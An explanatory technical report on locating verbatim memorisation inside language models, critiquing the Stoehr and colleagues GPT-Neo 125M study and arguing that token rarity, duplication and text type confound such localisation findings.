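# Token rarity and duplication as confounders when locating memorised text in language models

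## What it means to locate memorised text in a model

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and it sometimes reproduces passages of that writing word for word. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation. It raises privacy and copyright problems, and it has prompted research on localisation, which tries to identify the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, in this case reproducing memorised text. But memorised texts also tend to differ from other texts in how often they recur, which words they contain and how easy they are to predict. A part that responds strongly to memorised text may be responding to one of those differences.

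Memorised passages are often dull. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 125 million adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a public training set called the Pile. One paragraph the model reproduces is a Major League Baseball trademark notice. Given the first half, which ends at the silhouetted batter logo, the model continues the list with the World Series, the National League, the American League and so on, producing fifty tokens without an error. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, and can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Locating the memorised notice means finding which of the 125 million parameters produce that continuation.

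### What counts as memorised

The usual test for memorised text requires a prefix to prompt the model and a rule for choosing the tokens it generates. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if a *k*-token string *p* directly precedes *s* in the training data and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable.

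Studies choose different prefix and continuation lengths. Stoehr and colleagues used 50 tokens of each. Much of the work on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and saved intermediate versions, uses 32 of each, and calls a text that passes "32-extractable". In a test set weighted towards repeated text, Carlini and colleagues found that the six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of sequences from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token prefix. So a text that fails the test at one length may pass at another, and it can be called "non-memorised" only relative to a particular prompt.

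Exact match is also a strict cut-off, because one wrong token counts the same as fifty. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes an encyclopaedia stub on a Japanese handball player, where the greedy continuation had the 1984 Summer Olympics and the training text had 1988. Exact match counts this as a failure, but the error hardly suggests that the model had stored nothing. Whether a text passes can also depend on the hardware. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-tested sequences from a public list of 32-extractable Pythia texts and could not confirm 10 to 20% of them, probably because of small numerical differences between computing set-ups.

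One way to separate memorised from non-memorised text is to leave out the intermediate cases. Of 13,450 paragraphs, Stoehr and colleagues classed 442 as memorised because the model got all 50 continuation tokens right, and 12,422 as non-memorised because it got at most ten right before its first error. They excluded the remaining 586 from both sets.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. At each token's position, the embedding starts a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a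 feed-forward block.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. From the residual stream it computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and each earlier one. The better the query matches a key, the more weight the corresponding value gets in the head's output:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

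Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result to a vector that can be added to the residual stream. In the baseball notice, a head at the last token of the prefix might put most of its weight on an earlier "Baseball" and move information about that token to the last position.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a number that depends on how well the residual stream matches the neuron's input weights. That number scales the neuron's fixed output vector, which the block adds to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the older comparison of the block to a key-value memory, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output vector is the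 value returned.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Every attention head and feed-forward block only adds to the stream, so each token's final score is a sum with one term for each of them, plus one for the embedding. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each contributed. But the terms are not independent, because each addition also changes the input of every later layer.

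In this report, a component is any part of a model that researchers can single out, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a weight matrix. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward block. Each head has four weight matrices and each feed-forward block has two, so there are 600 matrices to search for a memorised passage.

### Four ways of locating a behaviour

All four methods give each component an attribution score, a number for how much the component matters to an output. They differ in how they calculate the score.

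Gradient attribution measures how much the model's error on a text would change if a weight changed slightly. Stoehr and colleagues computed these gradients for the last 50 tokens of each paragraph and scored each weight matrix by its largest absolute gradient.

Activation analysis compares a model's internal values as it processes different texts. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, counted how often attention heads put more than 95% of their attention on a single token. In GPT-2-XL, this happened 1.76 times as often on memorised sequences as on non-memorised ones.

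Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from a run on another text, and checks whether the output changes. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, did this with the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book. They overwrote the residual stream at a prefix token with its counterpart from a random text, and found that only some of the memorised words depended on the overwritten state.

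Ablation switches a component off, often by setting it to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. Eichin and colleagues report that intervening on a single attention head was enough to stop Pythia models of up to one billion parameters from reproducing the sampled sequences.

Gradients and activations show an association between a component and the memorised text. Patching and ablation give better evidence because they intervene on the model. However, Ferrando and colleagues point out that setting a value to zero can push a model into internal states that never arise in normal use, and that later components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

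Removing parts of a model can also reduce recitation by damaging its general ability to predict text. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 396 randomly chosen attention heads from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the number of memorised sequences it reproduced from 32-token prefixes fell from 20,000 to 4,326. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 7.56 to 18.30. Removing the same number of heads, chosen because they contributed little to predicting ordinary text, left 2,875 sequences and a perplexity of 7.32. Both removals greatly reduced recitation, so the damage from the random one shows only in the perplexity on ordinary text.

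### Predictability, rarity and duplication

Three properties of a text come up throughout this subject, and it is easy to run them together.

Predictability is a matter of what the model expects in context. The standard measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over the *n* tokens of the continuation:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is every token before token *i*, including the prefix. A low value means that the model assigned high probability to the text. Stoehr and colleagues give 0.259 for the baseball notice, which with natural logarithms corresponds to a typical probability of about 77% for each correct token. A newsletter sign-up notice in the same collection has a value of 1.074, or about 34%. The model still reproduces it exactly, because under greedy decoding the correct token only has to be more probable than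 any other token.

Token rarity measures how seldom a token occurs in a reference corpus, regardless of context. If $f(t)$ is the share of the corpus that token *t* makes up, then $-\log f(t)$ is a natural score, and averaging it over a text gives the formula above without the context. In the newsletter notice, "Washington" is a rare token and "of" is a common one.

The duplication count is the number of times a whole text occurs in the training data. Carlini and colleagues grouped sequences by this count, from 2 copies to about 900, and found that the chance of extraction rises linearly with the logarithm of the count.

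How often a passage is duplicated can be completely unrelated to how rare its words are. Stoehr and colleagues discarded paragraphs with words such as "license" and "copyright" because such paragraphs were disproportionately frequent, and the most repeated paragraph they kept still occurs 40,382 times in the Pile. So a software licence made up of ordinary words may well occur 40,000 times, while a village cricket club's team sheet, full of surnames that hardly appear anywhere else, may occur once.

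Shuffling a text's tokens separates all three properties. Huang and colleagues randomly reordered the tokens within each of a hundred texts. Doing this to the baseball notice would leave its average token rarity unchanged, but its duplication count would almost certainly drop to zero and its NLL would rise sharply.

Exact duplication counts miss near-copies. Huang and colleagues examined by hand the memorised sequences that seemed to occur very rarely in the training data of the largest Pythia model they used. About a fifth were variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording. Over half were templates, and the prompt usually supplied the content that varied. The training data may therefore contain nearly the same text several times even when the exact count is one.

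### Why localisation needs a comparison set

Suppose an attention head gets a high attribution score on the memorised baseball notice. That score alone is little evidence that the head is involved in recalling the notice, since the head might score as high on a recipe the model has not memorised. Researchers therefore compute the same score on texts that the model does not reproduce, and report the difference as the localisation.

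Even deciding whether a text is memorised, before trying to locate it in the model, requires a baseline. Carlini and colleagues gave passages from the Pile to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that was trained on the Pile. The passages GPT-2 completed correctly were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

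*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures the same effect using Wikipedia passages and the open model OLMo 2 32B. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of passages from its training data, but the false-positive rate, estimated from passages newer than the training data, was 1.84%. Predictable text therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

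Cooper and colleagues call a control "matched" only if it comes from the same source as the text under test and shares its format, length and any other feature that could affect the score. The only permitted difference is that the model never trained on the control. Localisation studies mostly use another kind of control, a text that *was* in the training data but that the model fails to continue. By the same logic, a matched control in these studies is a non-memorised text that equals a memorised one on stated properties, such as token rarity or duplication count. The strength of a claim based on such a control depends on which properties are matched.

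Some papers use "matched" more loosely than that. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call their non-memorised set matched, but they equalised the number of sequences and left matching on predictability to future work. Their two sets differed widely in predictability. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the top-scoring token led the runner-up by an average of 8.79 for memorised sequences and 2.01 for the others. Eichin and colleagues went further on duplication, dividing their controls into sequences with up to five copies and sequences with more than five.

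A memorised text may have no perfectly matched control. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes: the stories are almost certainly in the training data, and there will be no new ones by Conan Doyle to use as controls. Heavily repeated boilerplate probably poses a similar problem for localisation, because it may be hard to find a text that appears 40,000 times in the training data but that the model has not memorised.

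When a study links a component to memorised text, as Stoehr and colleagues did with one attention head in GPT-Neo 125M, the result has two possible interpretations. One is that the component does something during recitation that it does not do for comparable text. Huang and colleagues doubt this view, and note that if it were true, removing the component should remove the memorised passages and leave the model's other abilities intact.

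The rival reading is that the component processes a property that memorised texts happen to have, such as rare tokens or rigid formatting, and would be just as active on any other text with that property. Stopping a recitation by ablating the component is consistent with both readings, because a head that handles rare tokens in every kind of text could still supply the cue the model needs to continue the baseball notice. The two readings predict different activity on a text that has the same property but that the model has not memorised.

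## The finding that memorised paragraphs involve lower layers and one attention head

In the best-known attempt to locate memorised paragraphs, Stoehr and colleagues studied GPT-Neo 125M. They reported that the gradients of memorised paragraphs are larger in the lower layers, and that one attention head near the bottom of the model seems especially involved in reciting them. That head also puts most of its attention on rare tokens, so the study is a good test case for whether a localisation reflects memorisation or token rarity.

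Most of the comparisons are between 50 of the 442 memorised paragraphs and 50 of the 12,422 non-memorised ones.

### Changing one token of the prefix

In their first experiment, Stoehr and colleagues looked for the prefix tokens that a recitation depends on. They replaced one of the 50 prefix tokens with a random token from the vocabulary, let the model continue greedily, and counted how many tokens still matched before the first error. They then restored the token and repeated the test at the next position.

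A single early token can matter a great deal. In the newsletter notice, replacing one "email" cost 45 of the 50 matching tokens, although the word stands about 20 tokens before the continuation begins. On average, tokens close to the end of the prefix mattered most. Memorised paragraphs also withstood the changes better than non-memorised ones. (For non-memorised paragraphs the comparison has to be with the model's own unperturbed output, since the model gets at most ten tokens of the true text right.)

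Stoehr and colleagues take this as a hint that memorised paragraphs are more "baked" into the model, while other paragraphs easily change into an equally likely paraphrase. They may be right, but the model's higher confidence on memorised text would be enough to produce the same result. Changing a prefix token alters the output only if it shifts the scores enough for another token to outscore the original top token, whose lead is much larger on memorised text.

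The count of matching tokens also exaggerates some of the damage. One memorised paragraph is a sign-up notice from *The Nation*, whose continuation starts with "three actions in your inbox every week". After the perturbation, the model produced "03 in your inbox every week" and then the rest of the notice as before, including the subscription price. Because the count stops at the first error, this continuation scores zero. The baseball notice did lose its original content and became a passage about the logo of "the Koehlers".

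### Gradients in the lower layers

To move from tokens to weights, Stoehr and colleagues scored each weight matrix by its largest absolute gradient. For matrix *c* in layer *l* the score is

$$s_{l,c} = \max_d \left| \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{NLL}}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}} \right|$$

where *d* runs over the individual weights in the matrix. One extreme weight is therefore enough to give a whole matrix a high score.

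Stoehr and colleagues contradict themselves about the result. In the abstract, they write that gradients in the lower layers are larger for memorised than for non-memorised paragraphs, but in the caption of the main gradient plot, they write that memorised paragraphs have lower absolute gradients in those layers. As of September 2025, they had posted only the original version of March 2024, with no revision to resolve the contradiction.

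The rest of the paper suggests that the total gradient falls for memorised text while the lower layers' share of it rises. The fall in the total is to be expected. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $z_j$ of vocabulary item *j* is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y]$$

where *y* is the correct token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 77%, as it typically does in the baseball notice, the derivative for that token's score is −0.23. At 34%, the typical figure for the newsletter notice, it is −0.66. The gradient of every weight in the model passes through these numbers, so text that the model predicts confidently tends to produce small gradients everywhere.

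An invented example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose the gradients for a non-memorised paragraph add up to 10, with 4 in the lower half of the model, and those for a memorised paragraph add up to 5, with 3 in the lower half. The memorised paragraph then has a smaller gradient in the lower layers (3 rather than 4), as in the caption, but those layers hold a larger share of its total (60% rather than 40%). This agrees with the main text, where Stoehr and colleagues say that non-memorised paragraphs have larger gradients overall and that memorised ones have "more gradient flow" in lower layers. On this reading, the abstract is right about the lower layers' share of the gradient but misleading about its size.

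The model's confidence does not explain the change in shares in any simple way, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor would leave each layer's share unchanged. But Stoehr and colleagues grouped paragraphs by the number of correct tokens (0 to 10, 11 to 29, 30 to 49 and all 50) and found that the pattern changed gradually from one group to the next. A mechanism that switches on only for recitation would more naturally produce a jump at 50. A gradual change could reflect partial memorisation, or some other property that varies with the number of correct tokens.

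### Earlier evidence from idioms

Stoehr and colleagues point out that their result agrees with earlier work by Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022). *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* used a very different kind of text and another method, and also concluded that models retrieve memorised text in their early layers.

They chose idioms because a model can hardly work out an idiom's last word from general knowledge of the language. For example, "molehill" is hard to guess after "make a mountain out of a" unless one knows the phrase. To exclude guessable cases, they dropped idioms of fewer than four words, idioms whose last word other models could predict from a fragment ("go back to the drawing board"), and idioms whose last word resembled an earlier one ("boys will be boys"). This left 814 idioms. GPT-2 medium completed 364 of them correctly, and those formed its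 memorised set. The controls were the idioms it got wrong and Wikipedia extracts of similar length.

Haviv and colleagues then tracked each prediction through the model. The output matrix normally converts only the last layer's residual stream into token scores, but applying it after an earlier layer shows which token the model would choose at that point. For memorised idioms they found two phases. In the lower layers, the model's eventual answer rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top, although its probability stayed close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability rose steeply to more than 0.6. For the controls, the final probability was about 0.2, and the two phases were much harder to tell apart.

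They backed this up by intervening on 100 memorised idioms in GPT-2 medium. They zeroed all but the ten largest neuron contributions in each layer's feed-forward block, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the first layer changed the predicted word for every idiom. The effect fell sharply over the first ten layers, and intervening in the upper layers rarely changed the word.

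The intervention is weaker evidence than it looks, because Haviv and colleagues applied it only to memorised idioms. Removing most of the first layer's feed-forward output could well be just as destructive for an ordinary sentence. "Early" also refers to very different depths. In GPT-2 large, the first phase lasts until about layer 20 of 36, whereas the head that Stoehr and colleagues identify is in the second layer of 12.

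Haviv and colleagues checked whether token rarity explained why the answers to memorised idioms started from a worse rank than the controls' answers (about 6,000 against 3,000 in GPT-2 medium). The correlation between a token's rank after the first layer and its frequency in Wikipedia was −0.22 in GPT-2 medium and similarly weak in the other three models, with the opposite sign in one of them. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation, so rarity explains little of the difference in starting rank. However, they checked only the rarity of the word the model predicts, while Stoehr and colleagues' head responds to rare words in the prefix.

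### Fine-tuning the weights with the largest gradients

Stoehr and colleagues also wanted to know whether changing the high-gradient weights would remove the memorised text. They used a contrastive objective, which they adapted from work on image classifiers:

$$\mathrm{CO}(\theta) = -\,\mathrm{NLL}(x^{M};\theta) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(x^{NM};\,\theta,\theta_0\right)$$

Training minimises this quantity. The first term falls as the loss on one memorised paragraph $x^M$ rises. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on a batch of non-memorised paragraphs $x^{NM}$ have moved from those of the original weights $\theta_0$. The aim is to make the model worse at the memorised paragraph without changing its predictions on the non-memorised ones.

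The contrastive objective is sensible for training the model, but it does less to locate memorisation than it seems to. At the original weights the KL term is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Any score computed before the first update therefore comes entirely from the memorised paragraph, and the controls affect the scores only once the weights have moved. This probably explains why the contrastive scores looked so similar to the ordinary loss gradients on memorised text. The value matrix of the same head stood out most in both cases, but this agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

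Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients under this objective, taking ten steps with the Adam optimiser. They compared this with training all the weights and with training a random 0.1%. They aimed to reduce the number of matching tokens from 50 towards zero for the memorised paragraphs while keeping it at 50 for the controls, whose target was the model's own original continuation.

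Training only the high-gradient 0.1% of the weights removed more of the memorised text than training all the weights, and did less damage to the controls. Training a random 0.1% did not work at all. Stoehr and colleagues also tried to edit memorised paragraphs instead of removing them, by training the model towards the altered continuations from the prefix experiment. Training the high-gradient weights then worked about as well as training all of them, but editing was harder than removal. In both experiments, they found it difficult to change memorised paragraphs without changing others.

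The failure of the random weights is less informative than it may appear. On its first step, Adam moves each trainable weight by about the same distance $\eta$, in whichever direction improves the objective. If *S* is the set of trainable weights and $g_i$ the gradient for weight *i*, the improvement is approximately

$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|$$

For a set of fixed size, this sum is largest when *S* contains the weights with the largest gradients, so the selected weights should outperform a random set on almost any text, memorised or not. A stricter test would be to train the top 0.1% of weights for a *non-memorised* paragraph and see whether that also removed the memorised one. The advantage over training all the weights is more interesting because it does not follow from this argument.

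The selected weights are also distinct from the head. The 0.1% is on the order of 100,000 weights, which can come from any layer, and Stoehr and colleagues did not fine-tune the head by itself. A score of zero matching tokens does not show whether the model has lost the text or only one way of producing it, a question that later stress tests of unlearning examine.

### Why successful editing is weak evidence of location

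In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption behind such experiments, that the best place to change a behaviour is where the model implements it. They used 652 short facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

To locate a fact they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model may assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" brings this down to 0.001. One then restores the original internal values at a few layers and sees how much of the lost probability returns:

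$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring one stretch of layers brought the probability back to 0.5, the effect there would be about 0.54.

Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at various layers, for example by making the model output that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The edits did not work best at the layers with a large tracing effect for that fact, although they should have if location mattered. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

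One reason is that the average edit success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information built up in other layers. If so, a successful edit shows that editing that layer is sufficient to change the output, but editing other layers may work just as well.

They also tried to erase facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to what Stoehr and colleagues did with paragraphs. Tracing was no more useful for this kind of edit. Across all their edit types and editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

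Stoehr and colleagues knew of this work and presented their fine-tuning as a case in which localisation does help with editing. I think the two results are compatible, because localisation means something different in each study.

Causal tracing measures where information about a fact sits while the model processes a sentence. A gradient measures how much altering a weight would change the output, so it is unsurprising that the weights with the largest gradients are good places to edit. This does not show where the model stores the paragraph. Hase and colleagues caution that their results come from short facts and may not carry over to other kinds of knowledge.

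Checking a located component against random ones can also mislead. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An established method had selected 16 heads to edit, and with that method's own edits these heads clearly outperformed random sets of 16. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set, and the random heads did about as well as the selected ones. Of 24 heads they picked at random and edited one at a time, five were each as effective as fine-tuning across the whole model.

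Truthfulness is a much broader behaviour than reciting a baseball notice, and more places in a model may be able to influence it. Still, the result is relevant to the test on a random 0.1% of weights in GPT-Neo. Editing those weights with ten steps of one optimiser failed, but a better edit to the same weights might have succeeded.

Treating an attribution method's output as the true location can't settle the question either. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, points out that this would be circular, because a second method could then score well only by agreeing with the first.

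### Head 2 of layer 1

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out in the gradient scores. Stoehr and colleagues number from zero, so this is the third head of the second layer.

They first examined the head on single paragraphs. In the newsletter notice, its value activations had large gradients at "Subscribe" and "Washington", whereas most other heads in the layer had theirs at neighbouring tokens such as "of" and the full stop. The attention weights showed a similar pattern. From the first generated token, head 2 attended to words like "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers", while heads 3 to 11 attended mostly to punctuation and common function words. Replacing "email" had also done a lot of damage in the prefix experiment.

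To test this more widely, they counted how often each of the 34,562 distinct tokens occurs in their collection of paragraphs. Within each paragraph, they ranked the prefix tokens from rarest to most frequent, allowing ties. They then added up the attention each head gave to each rank over all paragraphs. For head 2, the correlation between attention and frequency was −0.97, the strongest of any head they compared.

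The correlation of −0.97 is good evidence that the head favours rare tokens, but it does not mean that the head always picks the rarest one. The correlation is between totals, and adding up thousands of paragraphs removes most of the scatter among individual tokens. Ties also affect the totals for every head, because repeated tokens share a rank and some later ranks stay empty, but head 2 still differs clearly from the others.

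The correlation is much weaker evidence about memorisation, because Stoehr and colleagues computed it over every paragraph in their collection, and only 442 of the 13,450 (about 3%) are memorised. It therefore mostly describes what the head does on text the model has not memorised. To connect the head to memorisation in particular, one would want to know whether it attends more to rare tokens when the paragraph is memorised, or whether its output has a greater effect there.

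### The rare-words conjecture

To explain what the head might do, Stoehr and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model could compute a signature of each paragraph as a "bag of its rare words" and use it to look up a stored paragraph.

At the end of the prefix in the baseball notice, head 2 might put most of its attention on a few distinctive tokens, perhaps those for "silhouetted" and "batter". Its output is a weighted sum of their value vectors, and "bag" is an apt word because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The head adds this sum to the residual stream. In a later layer, some feed-forward neurons might have input weights that match this combination, and their output vectors would raise the score of the notice's next token.

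The conjecture would explain why one distinctive word early in the prefix can be so important, since losing it changes the signature. It would also explain why searches for memorisation find a head that favours rare tokens, because a common word such as "of" occurs in nearly every paragraph and is useless for telling them apart.

Stoehr and colleagues show that the head gathers information from rare tokens, but they do not identify anything that uses this information as a signature of the paragraph, or a place where the paragraph is stored. Without evidence of both, we can't tell whether the head is part of a memory system or supplies information about topic that the model uses for all text.

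An experiment by Huang and colleagues makes it more plausible that attention and storage have separate roles in memorisation. They froze the attention heads of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and continued training it on data that included new sequences. When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorised an average of 40 tokens of it, about 80% of what it memorised with all its weights trainable. When a sequence appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model could not memorise it if only the feed-forward layers or only the attention heads were trainable. Huang and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers are necessary for verbatim memorisation and that the model can largely reuse attention it has learned from ordinary text.

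This fits the conjecture quite well, but it also makes it less clear what "memorisation head" would mean. A frozen head cannot have learned anything about the new sequence. If head 2 works in the same way, it could be necessary for reciting the baseball notice without containing anything specific to it.

Stoehr and colleagues did not switch the head off to see whether recitation stopped. Eichin and colleagues have since stopped recitation in Pythia models by intervening on a small set of influential parameters, mostly in the lower attention and feed-forward layers.

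### Evidence that points to other components

Stoehr and colleagues describe memorisation as spread across several layers and components, rather than located in the head alone. One of their methods points to components other than head 2.

That method was activation patching, which they report in an appendix. They took 50 memorised paragraphs and the altered versions from the prefix experiment. At the position of the altered token, they copied internal values between the two versions' runs, in both directions, and measured the change in loss at the first continuation token the alteration had affected. They report that patching picked out different components from the activation gradients, which at the same positions were large in the keys and queries of layer 2. Patching is the more direct test, so the disagreement is evidence against giving head 2 a special role.

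Work on other models also suggests that many heads contribute. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested the removal of two different sets of heads from GPT-2-XL, one chosen to preserve performance on Wikipedia text and the other to preserve performance on a word-prediction test. The number of sequences recited from 32-token prefixes fell from 5,540 to 473 without the first set and to 1,133 without the second. They infer that no single narrow group of heads is responsible. However, the sets contain 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads, so they must share at least 87, and these could include a small essential group.

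*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compares the most important heads for memorised text from different domains. In both Pythia 12B and OLMo2 13B, the top 20% of heads for one domain overlapped with the top 20% for another by only around 20%. If that figure is the share of one set that also appears in the other, two random selections would overlap by about as much. A head that served as a general index to memorised paragraphs should be among the top heads for every domain, although a few such heads could exist without raising the overlap much.

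Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) ran the closest follow-up, *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, on the same model, GPT-Neo 125M, with the same split into 50 prefix and 50 continuation tokens. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that reproduce the whole model's behaviour on a task. They began with 4,047 memorised passages from Wikipedia and shortened each prefix until the model was about to diverge from the memorised text.

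For one task, they compared two continuations of the same prefix. For example, "Marek (…) is a Polish weightlifter" continues either with a full stop, as in the memorised text, or with "who", which the model rates as more likely. After the full stop, the memorised next word is "He". A circuit of 14 connections, 0.04% of the total, was enough to account for the difference. For the other task, which concerns whether the model starts reciting, they found a circuit of 141 connections. Replacing the values in this circuit with values from the non-memorised branch cut the model's accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to 12%.

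Lasy and colleagues see a conflict with the earlier finding that memorised text is hard to corrupt. They suggest that a compact "trigger" controls when the model recites, while the stored text is spread through the model. The findings may not actually conflict, since replacing a word in the prefix is very different from overwriting internal values. Lasy and colleagues were also wary of the 14-connection circuit, and both circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced the paired values with zeros or averages.

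The design does largely control for the rarity of the prefix, because the two versions of the weightlifter sentence share every token except the last. But the last token introduces another confounder, because "He" can naturally start a sentence after a full stop but cannot follow "who". A circuit that only detects the end of a sentence could therefore pass the test without recalling anything about Marek. In the task on starting to recite, Lasy and colleagues paired each memorised prefix with the non-memorised one closest to it in meaning, but did not match the two on token rarity. For example, they paired a prefix about a South Korean fencer with one about a South Korean sprinter.

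## How rarity, duplication and text type can produce the same finding

Texts paired by meaning, such as Lasy and colleagues' fencer and sprinter texts, can still differ in rarity, duplication and format. Any of these differences can change a component's score.

### Splitting the gap into parts

The simplest way to set this out is to assume that the effects add up. The gap between a component's average attribution score on memorised texts and its average on the controls is then

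$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \beta_M + \beta_R\,\Delta R + \beta_D\,\Delta D + \beta_L\,\Delta L + \beta_T\,\Delta T$$

Here $\beta_M$ is the effect of memorisation itself, which a localisation study is meant to measure. $\Delta R$ is the average token rarity of the memorised texts minus that of the controls, and $\beta_R$ is how much the component's score changes per unit of rarity. The remaining terms are defined the same way for duplication count (*D*), loss (*L*) and text type (*T*, for example the share of HTML pages in each group).

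Each of these extra terms is the component's response to a property multiplied by the difference between the two groups in that property, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Matching reduces the difference between the groups, so researchers can use matching without knowing what the component responds to.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the share of an attention head's attention going to the rarest token in the prefix depends only on that token's rarity. The share is 0.10 plus 0.03 for each unit of $-\log f$, where $f$ is the token's frequency. In the memorised texts, the rarest token averages 9 on this scale, or about one occurrence per 8,100 tokens. In the controls, it averages 7, or about one per 1,100. The head's average attention to the rarest token is then 0.37 in the memorised texts and 0.31 in the controls, a gap of 0.06 even though memorisation has no effect on the head.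 Matching each memorised text with a control whose rarest token is equally rare reduces the gap to zero.

The table adds two variants in which memorisation raises the head's attention by 0.02.

| Invented case | Rarity, memorised | Rarity, controls | True effect | Unmatched gap | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head responds to rarity only | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Memorised texts have rarer tokens | 9 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
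| Memorised texts have commoner tokens | 7 | 9 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the unmatched gap has the wrong sign. An unmatched gap can therefore be too small as well as too large, so it matters a great deal whether memorised text in real data has rarer or more common tokens than the text it is compared with.

A matched gap of zero would not rule out the rare-words conjecture of Stoehr and colleagues, because a head that only collects distinctive words for a later component could respond to memorised text as it does to any other text with equally rare words. A better test would use the effect of ablation as the outcome variable, measuring how far the probability of the next token falls when researchers remove the head, on both memorised texts and rarity-matched controls.

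### The control groups of the 2024 study

Stoehr and colleagues sorted their paragraphs only by the number of tokens the model reproduced correctly before its first error. Before sorting, they filtered the whole collection to remove licence and copyright notices, paragraphs with words such as "TripAdvisor" and "href", and paragraphs in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, which were mostly white space. These filters made the collection more varied but did not make the memorised and non-memorised groups more alike. The paper describes no matching on duplication count, token rarity or text type, although the data included every paragraph's duplication count.

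The memorised and non-memorised paragraphs probably differ a good deal in text type. Stoehr and colleagues print five memorised paragraphs as representative: a piece of JavaScript from a documentation page, an HTML navigation bar, two newsletter sign-ups and the baseball notice. Websites reproduce all of these automatically on many pages. They print no corresponding list of non-memorised paragraphs, so the size of the difference is unknown. They did notice that the sorting rule affects the mix of text types. Splitting the paragraphs by loss would have put even more code in the memorised set, since code generally has a lower loss.

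The correlation of −0.97 between the head's attention and token frequency covers all the paragraphs together, so it does not compare memorised paragraphs with the rest. Comparing them would require calculating the correlation separately for the 442 memorised paragraphs and the 12,422 others, ideally with the overall rarity of their prefixes held equal.

Stoehr and colleagues ranked tokens by rarity within each paragraph, so even a paragraph made up entirely of common words has a rarest token. "Subscribe" can rank near the top in a newsletter notice although it is a common word on the web. We therefore cannot tell from the correlation whether the head responds to rarity itself or to words that are just rarer than the rest of their paragraph.

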